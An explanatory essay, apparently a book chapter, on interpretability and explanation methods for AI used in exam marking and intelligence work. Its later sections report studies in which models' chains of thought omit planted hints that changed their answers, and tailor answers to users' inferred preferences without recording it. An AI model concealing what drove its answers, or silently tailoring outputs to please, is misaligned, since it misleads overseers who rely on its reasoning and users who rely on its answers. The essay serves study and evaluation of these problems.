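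A board can study how its own examiners marked in the past, but nobody outside the developer can examine the text from which a commercial chatbot learned. This weakens the prompted model's apparent advantage in the row on human bias. If the prompt includes a few marked examples, the examiners' bias can also enter through them.

More opaque systems don't always mark better. Williamson cites research in which black-box scoring did no better than other automated marking, and notes that models built for one essay question still tend to beat general-purpose ones. But English exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never trial them first, so they rarely have marked answers to train on. They can use a prompted model on a new question the same day. For a question whose only answer is "oxygen", a list of acceptable spellings is enough, once the principal examiner has decided whether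 the chemical symbol counts.

Williamson describes three ways to deal with systems that nobody can explain. A board can avoid them or limit their role, settle for a partial explanation, or apply explanation methods to the marks afterwards.

Institutions can choose tools that are only partly opaque. Some marking software matches each new answer against answers that examiners have already marked. If the answer is short, a teacher can show the student the earlier answer, and she can judge whether hers means the same thing. Developers can also use a neural network to extract features and then combine them in a readable formula, although the features themselves may remain obscure.

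### When a simple model is accurate enough

The best-known case for avoiding black boxes altogether is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, mileage or previous faults. When such data is well prepared, she says, a short list of rules often predicts about as accurately as a neural network.

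She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by using the results of interpretable models to find and correct errors in the data. Her other main example is COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, whose workings are secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. The long form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

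An interpretable model also lets users see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. A workshop officer using a maintenance score based only on mileage, age and fault reports can see that it doesn't account for last month's desert exercise, and can call the vehicles in early.

Many decisions in schools and armed forces resemble her examples. A college might predict which students will drop out from attendance and grades, and a supply unit might predict demand for spare parts from past orders. Anyone who uses a chatbot for these predictions gives up an explanation, probably without gaining accuracy.

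The argument is weaker for open-ended text, because somebody must first turn an essay into a table of features. Software can easily count the sources a student cites, but whether a source supports the claim next to it is much harder to express as a number. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there too. She had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she was writing four years before ChatGPT, about predictions in fields such as health care and finance.

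The argument for replacing a black box with a short set of rules barely applies when the output is a piece of writing, because no such set of rules can write a decent summary of forty intelligence reports. An analyst who wants to avoid the black box has to write the summary herself, perhaps using a search tool to find the relevant reports.

Guide Labs claims to have moved that boundary. *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a language model that can trace every token it generates to the prompt, to concepts that people can understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), also from Guide Labs, adds that, with the right design, capability and interpretability both improve as models grow. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and the comparisons are with models of similar size, so they provide little evidence about the largest commercial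 ones. Even if the tracing works perfectly, a record of the concepts behind each of several hundred tokens does not amount to a reason that a student could dispute.

### Concept bottleneck models

The concept bottleneck model is a more practical compromise for marking. It first scores the essay on each of several named criteria, then calculates the mark from those scores alone, whereas an ordinary neural marker produces a mark directly from the essay.

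In a simplified version, each point for evidence might be worth 2 marks, each point for organisation 1 and each point for grammar half a mark. An essay with scores of 3, 2 and 4 would get 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. A teacher who thinks the software scored the evidence too low can change the 3 to a 4 and know exactly why the mark rises to 12.

In *EssayCBM*, Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a demonstration of this kind for argumentative essays. It scores eight criteria, including thesis clarity, use of evidence, grammar and critical thinking, and a teacher can edit any of the scores. The team tried the design with four underlying networks and found that the bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The share of essays graded correctly ranged from 1.3 percentage points below the ordinary version to 1 point above it.

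A largely overlapping team ran a bigger test in *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using about 2,300 short answers, 17,300 essays and 31,100 answers to reading questions. With RoBERTa, an older language model, as the underlying network, the bottleneck version correctly graded 74.6% of the short answers in the test set, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary version. On essays, the figures were 64.2% and 62.0%. With T5-Base instead, the ordinary version did better on the short answers, by 74.1% to 72.4%. The two designs therefore look roughly equally accurate. Prompted chat models did much worse, but the team tested only small, old ones, so the result is a poor guide to current products.

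Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the grade depends on the criteria by replacing some of the software's criterion scores with wrong or random ones. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 to 45 points, which is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, at least for the step from criteria to grade. However, substituting the correct scores barely improved the grades. The substitutions stood in for teachers' corrections, so the experiment does not show how real teachers would use the controls or how often they would spot a bad score.

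The main weakness is that the criterion scores still come from a neural network. In the RoBERTa version, only about 64% of them matched the reference scores for the essays. A student can learn that a low score for evidence pulled her grade down, but not why the network gave her that score, so somebody still has to find the paragraph where the evidence is missing. Opaque AI models also helped produce the reference scores, so a readable model trained on those scores partly copies their judgement. Chaudhary and colleagues generated their reference scores with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then verified them for consistency. Zhao and colleagues had two AI models score the answers before three experts reviewed them.

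To reduce errors, REC-CBM also adjusts the scores for related criteria in light of one another before it calculates the grade. That may well help on average, but it makes the grade harder to explain, because a correction to the organisation score can also affect the evidence score the software uses.

A concept bottleneck does not guarantee a usable tool. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to larger models and reported text classification results that matched and sometimes beat those of black boxes. When Zhao and colleagues tried that method on grading, it appeared to give nearly every answer the most common grade.

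In principle, the same design would suit a military tool that sorts reports by urgency, using criteria such as the reliability of the source, the age of the report and the threat to life. But someone would first have to score thousands of reports on each criterion, and for secret material this would take people with security clearance thousands of hours.

### Settling for a partial explanation

Some assessment specialists think full interpretability is too much to ask of modern systems. Ferrara and Qunbar, whose 2022 proposal Williamson discusses, would accept automated marks if significant portions of the features the system uses are explainable and relevant to what the exam tests, and if the marks are at least as accurate as human marking.

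It is hard to say what counts as "significant portions". Counting the explainable features would tell us little, since one feature can influence the mark more than a hundred others. Williamson suggests asking how much of the variation in marks the explainable features account for. A figure of 85%, for example, might satisfy a regulator who wants to know what the system generally rewards. But for one student the unexplained part might be the two marks that separated her from a higher grade, and an average across the cohort doesn't give her a reason for her own mark that she could challenge on appeal.

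Williamson also mentions the more radical idea of designing the exam and the marking software together. Experts would decide what good performance looks like, which tasks bring it out and which features of an answer should count. A history exam might ask students to put each claim and its supporting source in separate boxes, so that the software has less to infer. But the exam could slowly turn into a test of whatever the software can measure.

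### How SHAP divides up a mark

An institution that has already chosen a general-purpose chatbot can no longer avoid opacity through the tool's design. It can only investigate the outputs, usually with feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a marking tool gives 50 to a short essay without evidence, 56 to a long essay without evidence, 58 to a short essay with evidence, and 68 to a long essay with evidence. Length alone adds 6 marks and evidence alone adds 8, but together they add 18, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects. To divide the 18 marks, SHAP calculates how much length and evidence each add in both orders in which a student could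 make the two changes, then averages the results for each.

| Order of changes | Marks credited to length | Marks credited to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length, then evidence | 6 (from 50 to 56) | 12 (from 56 to 68) |
| Evidence, then length | 10 (from 58 to 68) | 8 (from 50 to 58) |
| Average | 8 | 10 |

Length therefore gets 8 of the added marks and evidence gets 10. For any number of features n, the share of feature i is

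φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the mark the tool gives when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this proportion is one half for each S.

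The calculation grows quickly with the number of features. It needs 4 marks from the tool for two features and more than a million for 20. Real software samples the combinations or uses shortcuts, so its figures are usually estimates.

It is useful to know that length earned 8 marks, because the mark scheme may give no credit for it. But the numbers do not show that 68 is the right mark or that the evidence is true. A tool could credit 10 marks to a source the student invented. The numbers would also be poor advice for a student, because evidence in this example adds 8 marks to a short essay and 12 to a long one, rather than 10 to either.

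The shares also depend on which essay is used for comparison. If that essay is already long, its score starts at 56, so length gets nothing and evidence gets the remaining 12. Both calculations are correct, so a chart of SHAP values is incomplete unless the supplier names the comparison.

### LIME and saliency maps

LIME, another common method, makes many copies of the essay with different words missing and has the tool mark each one. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the marks from the words that remain, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The words with the greatest effect in that formula become the explanation. Because the software removes words at random, a second run can give a somewhat different explanation of the same mark.

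SHAP and LIME work without access to the model's internals, which makes them attractive to users of a commercial chatbot. But both need to run the model many times. If LIME uses 1,000 copies of an essay and the chatbot takes two seconds to mark each one, explaining one mark takes more than half an hour if it marks them one at a time, and the school pays for every copy. A generative tool may also give the same essay 61 on one run and 63 on the next. The software could then attribute this random two-mark difference to a word, unless it runs each copy several times.

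Both methods also need a number to divide up, such as a mark or the probability of the word "hostile". A three-paragraph intelligence assessment is not a number. Software can explain the probability of each token in it separately, but this gives the analyst hundreds of small explanations and none of the argument as a whole.

A saliency map colours the words of a text, or the parts of an image, that most affected the output. Software often produces it by measuring how a tiny change in each input number would change the score, which requires access to the model itself. Even a convincing map shows only which parts of the input matter, not how the model uses them. In Rudin's example, a network processes a photograph of a husky, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

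An analyst with drone footage could face the same problem. If the map highlights a truck, she still does not know why the network labelled it a missile launcher and not a fuel tanker. She can also generate a map for "fuel tanker", but if the two maps look alike, they give her no reason to prefer either label.

### How attribution methods mislead

LIME's formula only approximates the model, so it can match the model's predictions while relying on different factors. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a separate program could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and wrongly indicate that the model uses race. Even an imitation that matches the model in 90% of cases would fail on about 100 scripts in a batch of 1,000, and a teacher reading one explanation cannot tell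 whether her script is among them.

Deleting words can also create essays that no student would write. The mark a tool gives a paragraph with every third word missing is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary prose. When two features nearly always occur together, as length and detail do, the explanation software has to make up cases that have one without the other, and the shares it assigns to each feature depend on those made-up cases.

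Lottridge and colleagues, specialists in automated marking whom Williamson cites, judged in 2024 that no explanation method for deep neural networks gave excellent results and that saliency values could not satisfactorily explain AI-generated marks. Pafla and colleagues point to studies in which displays of such values persuaded people without helping them, and sometimes made them rely more on wrong outputs.

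Attribution is more useful across many cases than for a single one. If it attributes a large share of the marks to length in many scripts, a board has reason to investigate, even if some of the individual figures are inaccurate. Casabianca and colleagues, also cited by Williamson, recommend that subject experts examine saliency results for signs of bias and compare them between groups of students. A school could hire an analyst to do this once a year, but could hardly do so for each appeal.

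Exam boards can run these methods only on answers that students have written and the tool has marked. For a new question, a board has to try the question out on students in advance or wait until after the exam.

### Research on what happens inside the model

Feature attribution relates inputs to outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the calculations in between, hoping to explain what the patterns inside a network represent and how one leads to another. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from explanations of single outputs.

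A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the units' raw values are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those values as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Researchers label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a team at Anthropic extracted millions of such patterns from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that pattern, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers, which showed that the pattern affected what the model wrote.

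Circuit tracing links these patterns into a chain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the team found an intermediate pattern for Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as they had predicted. This is evidence that the intermediate step helped cause the answer, which a plausible story about the output would not provide.

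It is also a very small example. Anthropic said at the time that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Student essays and intelligence reports are many times longer. Results with sparse autoencoders have been mixed. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that these tools were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it gave the research lower priority.

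Pafla and colleagues raise the more basic objection that features and circuits are simplified substitutes for the model, and that readers can mistake the researchers' categories for the model's own. A researcher might label a pattern "hostile intent" because it responds to threats in the texts she checked. If it also responds to chess commentary, an officer who saw the label in a report would draw the wrong conclusion.

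An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot do any of this work because the supplier does not release the weights or the intermediate numbers. A defence ministry that runs an openly available model on its own machines could, if it employed the specialists. The work would be most useful after a repeated failure, when engineers have weeks to look for the cause, and would not help a commander who has to decide tonight.

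### What DARPA learned about explanations

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. One of its two problem areas resembled an intelligence analyst's job, in which a system flags items in a large collection of images and video and a person decides which to pursue. The other concerned autonomous systems such as drones.

The programme began from the assumption that more accurate techniques are less explainable, which Rudin disputes. Its announcement included a graph of this trade-off, but Rudin points out that the axes had no scale and that the graph wasn't based on any data. She thinks the belief did harm because it led researchers to give up on interpretable models without trying them.

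David Gunning and three colleagues reviewed the program's results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (2021). People generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but improving their performance was harder. Explanations helped when the task was difficult enough for people to need them, though the effort of reading them could also make people do worse. They were more useful when the system was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Gunning and his colleagues also concluded that different users need different explanations.

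The programme ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its findings provide no direct evidence about chatbots. They do give buyers a reason to be wary of satisfaction surveys. If a supplier reports that officers liked the explanations, the buyer should ask whether the explanations helped officers make better decisions, and especially whether officers caught more of the system's mistakes.

### What each method demands

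The ratings below assume an institution with no machine-learning specialist of its own.

| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Skill needed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interpretable model | How each input changes the output | The rule itself | Little to use; statistical training to build | Minutes per case; weeks to build | Low |
| Concept bottleneck model | How scores on named criteria produce the result | A purpose-built product | Little to use; machine-learning engineers to build | Minutes per case; months to build and label | High at first, then low |
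| SHAP or LIME | An estimated share of a numerical output for each part of the input | Permission to query the tool many times | A data analyst | Minutes to hours per case | Moderate, and rises with use |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input affected the output most | Usually the model's weights, unless the product includes maps | An engineer to set up; caution to read | Seconds per case after setup | Moderate at first, then low |
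| Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | Some of the patterns and steps inside the model | The weights and intermediate numbers | Specialist researchers | Hours or more for one short prompt | Very high |

A teacher or officer can use the first two methods without help, but only if somebody chose or built the right tool beforehand. The other methods are jobs for a central team, such as an exam board's research department or a ministry's test unit. Two easier techniques, asking the model for its reasons and changing one fact to see whether the output changes, need no special access, but they also have limits.

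### Questions to put to a supplier

A buyer without technical training can still learn a lot from a supplier's answers, and has the most influence before signing the contract. Several of these questions are based on the evidence that Casabianca and colleagues recommend collecting for AI-generated marks.

1. Which model does the product use, and why did you choose it? The answer should include a version, and the contract should require notice before it changes.
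2. What instructions or examples does the product add to our prompt? If they are secret, an auditor or a cleared inspector should be able to read them.
3. Have you compared the tool with a simpler, interpretable one on the same task? A supplier who has never tried cannot know that the opacity buys any accuracy.
4. What do you mean by "explainable"? The buyer needs to know whether the explanation is part of the calculation, as in a concept bottleneck, or whether software produces it afterwards.
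5. How do you know that the explanations are faithful? Positive comments from users are no answer. A good one describes an experiment in which the supplier changed the supposed cause and the output changed as predicted.
6. If you use SHAP or a saliency map, what do you compare each case with, and can we see the map for the answer the system rejected?
7. If a user corrects one criterion, does the software recalculate the result, or does the model write a new answer? Only a recalculation shows exactly what the correction did.
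8. How much do the outputs vary when you repeat the same input, today and three months later?
9. What does the tool reward or react to that it should not, such as length, dialect or a place name, and how did you look for it?
10. What do you know about the data from which the model learned, and which groups or types of case does it handle badly?
11. What will you hand over if a student appeals, a court asks or an investigator opens an inquiry, and how long will you keep it?

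Some refusals are reasonable, since a supplier may not own the underlying model, or a defence contractor may have to withhold test results from anyone without clearance. The buyer can then ask for an independent inspection under suitable terms. If the supplier refuses that too, the buyer can still use the product for work that nobody will have to defend, such as drafting practice questions or formatting routine reports.

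## Asking a model for its reasons

Any teacher or officer with a chatbot can ask it why it gave an essay 12 out of 20 or flagged a report as urgent. This takes seconds and needs no access to the model's internals. The reply is a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a language model writes for its own output. Self-explanations usually read well, but experiments suggest that they often leave out something that influenced the output.

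### What happens when a user asks why

When a teacher types "why this mark?", the software adds her question to the conversation and the model continues the text. The model cannot look up the reasons, because the system does not record which features of the essay raised or lowered the mark. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) repeats an argument by the researcher Advait Sarkar that the model writes the explanation by the same process as the original answer, without any information about how that process ran the first time.

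A teacher can test this by pasting an essay into a new conversation, telling the chatbot that it gave the essay 9, and asking why. It will probably list weaknesses. If she says 16 instead, it will probably list strengths. Both lists may be accurate, because most essays have strengths and weaknesses, but they can't describe how the model reached those marks, because it never gave them.

A model's explanation of its own decision can still be correct. If an essay answers the wrong question, the model may give it a low mark for that reason and mention the problem afterwards. But a user who sees only the reply cannot tell whether a convincing explanation is correct.

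Asking for reasons in the original prompt can also change the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which such a request made models' answers less accurate. A tutor who asks for reasons when marking some students' work but not others' is using two slightly different marking procedures.

### Reasons written before the answer

A model's written reasons can influence the mark it gives only if it writes them first, because they then become part of the text from which it calculates the mark. This is how a chain of thought works, and it is a good reason to have a chatbot go through the criteria before it gives a mark.

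Reasoning written before an answer can still be post hoc, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably did not depend on that reasoning. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

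*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that predicted its answer. Strengthening or weakening this pattern shifted the answer far more than equally large changes unrelated to it. When the researchers steered the model towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes stated false facts in support, and sometimes stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. A careful reader can catch that faulty conclusion from the reasoning alone, but a marker has to go back to the student's script to catch a false fact.

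### Experiments with planted hints

Nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary output, so researchers introduce one. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Young traces this design to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer an expert supposedly favoured. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. That work predates today's reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought.

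Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

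Young's own study is a larger replication with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted wrong answer. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the answer's dependence on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

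The kind of hint mattered a great deal.

| What the prompt claimed | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

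The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Young left it out of this comparison because it changed few answers.

The low figure for the professor hint should worry teachers, because writing "I was thinking about 12" in a prompt gives the chatbot a similar hint. It may return 12 with a page of reasons about evidence and structure, without mentioning the teacher's suggestion. Teachers can guard against this by leaving their own view out of the prompt. The low figure for earlier answers is a reason to start a new conversation when seeking a second opinion.

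The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found that 74.4% mentioned the hint. Adding a panel of AI judges for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%, while the stricter Claude judge gave the 69.7% above. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different standards, or the model had changed. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "75% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also states which hints it used and how it counted. Even in Young's results, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's changed answers came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint.

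### When the influence comes from a document

In these experiments the hint was in the prompt, where a user could at least reread it. Many newer tools also search a person's emails, notes or files, and their contents can influence the output too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models. Each model received material that revealed a preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, and a question whose answer that preference might affect. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, and either as a plain summary or in raw emails, notes and browsing history.

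About half of the answers followed the preference, however the model received it. But every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. It was also less likely to do so when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another.

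The measure that matters most to a reviewer is the share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 20 of those 50, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would miss 30 tailored answers in every 100.

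A staff officer might face the same problem with a planning tool that can read his inbox, where the commander has praised the southern route in several emails. The tool recommends the southern route, and the reasons it gives are about bridges and fuel. The experiment did not test military planning, but it gives him a reason to ask again without letting the tool read the inbox.

Instructions help only a little. A system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and message for seven of the 15 models, sometimes only because their reasoning about messages became less open. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

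*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a replication across eleven models, is more encouraging. If a model needs several steps of working to exploit a cue, those steps are more likely to appear in the text. A model can copy "the answer is C" without mentioning it, and some outputs in the study consisted of the planted letter with no reasoning. A chain of thought is therefore more informative about a long calculation of fuel and distances than about a small push from 13 marks to 12, which takes no working.

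Bowen Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, also argue that an imperfect chain of thought can still help people spot bad behaviour. Someone who reads in the reasoning that the model relied on the teacher's suggestion or on a leaked answer has a strong reason to reject the output, but would learn much less from finding no such statement.

### Why users often see only a summary

The "reasoning" panel of a commercial chatbot may show a summary instead of the model's chain of thought. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions protections that leading American AI companies introduced over the previous year to keep raw reasoning from users. The researchers noticed them because Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes printed what looked like raw reasoning, with false starts and corrections, where they expected an ordinary answer. A summary may leave out those false starts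 and corrections, and because it is also generated text, it can contain mistakes of its own.

The final answer often reveals even less than the reasoning. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A word search is a crude test, but a gap this wide suggests that a user who files only the final answer may lose the most useful evidence.

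An exam board or ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save the model's full reasoning, but a school that uses a commercial product usually gets only what the supplier shows.

### Rationales for marks

The planted-hint experiments used questions with one correct answer, so they differ from essay marking. There is less research on marking, but it shows several ways a good rationale can accompany a mark that does not follow from it.

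*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI marking of students' mathematical reasoning with experts' marks. In two of the cases it describes, the AI marker identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The experts required the steps in the mark scheme, while the AI marker was lenient if the answer seemed to be heading in the right direction. In both cases the rationale described the script accurately, so a student could not fault it, but it did not support the mark.

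*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces three models' rationales for their scores on one answer in a Thai law exam. A human examiner had noted that the answer omitted Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. All three models identified the omission and put the answer in the same band. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the right reasoning was present despite the omission and gave 6. GPT-5.4 Pro also described the reasoning as sound but gave 5.5. Claude 4.6 Opus described the missing section as decisive and also gave 5.5. A candidate who read all three rationales would still not know whether omitting the section lowers the score by half a mark.

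Comparing a model's reasons with an examiner's does not show how the model reached its score either. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, turned each rationale into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. This can help explain why a model and a human disagree about a score. But a high similarity shows only that the model writes about essays as examiners do, which is unsurprising for a model that learned from human writing. *AutoSCORE* (2025) makes the related point that a model can match human scores by a different process that nobody can trace, and argues for an explicit step that checks each criterion separately.

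A more direct test is to delete the sentences that a rationale cites as important and see whether the rating changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies this test to ratings of classroom teaching and compares the sentences a model picks with those that SHAP picks, a comparison it says nobody had made systematically in education before. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests work well on language models, because a model may fill the gap from general knowledge or react to the oddness of the remaining text. An unchanged rating is stronger evidence against the rationale than a changed rating is for it.

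Explanations that a model writes after a correction can mislead in another way. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers on happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and most of the models often assigned it to an adult. When Lee revealed who had written each answer, one model's explanations mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 cases. That model was the least accurate of the six and stated the highest confidence. Its explanation of the error was reasonable, but was no evidence that the model would judge better in other conversations.

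The result also matters to a panel that suspects cheating. "This sounds too mature for a 17-year-old" is the inference that failed, and a chatbot can write a persuasive paragraph supporting it.

### How much a stated confidence is worth

Users also ask a model how sure it is. The answer may be "85%", which looks like a measurement. A user could mistake two quite different numbers for the chance that an output is right.

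The first is the probability the model assigns to each token, which measures how likely the wording is, not whether it is true. Suppose a summary has reached "The convoy left at" and the model gives "dawn" 40%, "sunrise" 30% and "daybreak" 20%. All three mean the same thing, so 40% understates the probability the model gives to an early departure. If the original report gave no time, all three are invented, and their combined 90% is no evidence of when the convoy left.

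The second number is the percentage the model writes when someone asks, which is generated text like the rest of its output. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), training teaches a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often those people are right.

A model's stated confidence may contain some information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models compute something like a confidence level while they produce an answer and use it when asked how confident they are. But it reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than stated confidence did, but few chatbot users can see it.

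A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

B = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It would get the same score if it always said 50%, so its overconfidence cancels out the benefit of being right more often than not. If it always said 70%, it would score 0.21.

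*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random but states suitable odds of being right. Two models scored better than the one human tester. Scores generally improved with model size and longer reasoning, but newer models did not always score better. The test is small, and models that are well calibrated on it may not be well calibrated on essays or intercepted messages.

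Lee's experiment shows that confidence and accuracy can differ widely on an unusual task. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right.

| Model | Matches that were correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

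The table covers only three texts, which Lee chose because they contradict the stereotype, so it does not rank the models. It does show that a reader who compared the models' stated confidence would have trusted the wrong ones. For five of the six models, confidence was no higher, or was lower, when the answer was right than when it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence nearly matches its accuracy, but this could happen even if the model gave 64% for every answer, and then the number could not help anyone decide which answers to check.

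A model's stated confidence can help rank its outputs even when the percentages are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state its estimate for each. They then asked it to resolve the 87 that remained after an audit. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An analyst with a similar signal could check the least confident outputs first, but would still need to check the confident ones.

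A supplier can recalibrate a tool's confidence percentages on cases with known answers, but the correction may fail when the cases change. Until an institution has compared these percentages with the tool's results on the institution's own material, readers should disregard a figure such as "85%" in a marking note or an intelligence assessment, and it is safer to leave it out.

### Using a rationale as a list of claims

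Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people in high-stakes work treat a model's explanations of its own outputs as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. They call explanations that help people decide and act "actionable". Their position paper does not test the proposal.

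It also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is right if the action depends on knowing what the model did, as when an engineer repairs a fault, but it seems too strict for a teacher marking essays. She can check a comment such as "The essay never discusses a second cause" against the script and, if it is true, rely on it, whatever led the model to write it.

Suppose a student has written about why the League of Nations failed to stop Italy's invasion of Abyssinia in 1935. The mark scheme gives 9 to 12 marks for explaining one cause with accurate evidence, and 13 to 16 for explaining at least two. A chatbot proposes 12. It writes that the essay argues clearly that British and French self-interest was to blame, and supports this with the Hoare–Laval Pact, the lack of an oil embargo and the open Suez Canal, but misdates the pact to 1936 and considers no other cause.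 It also calls the conclusion repetitive and places the essay at the top of the lower band.

The teacher splits this into separate claims and takes each one to the script.

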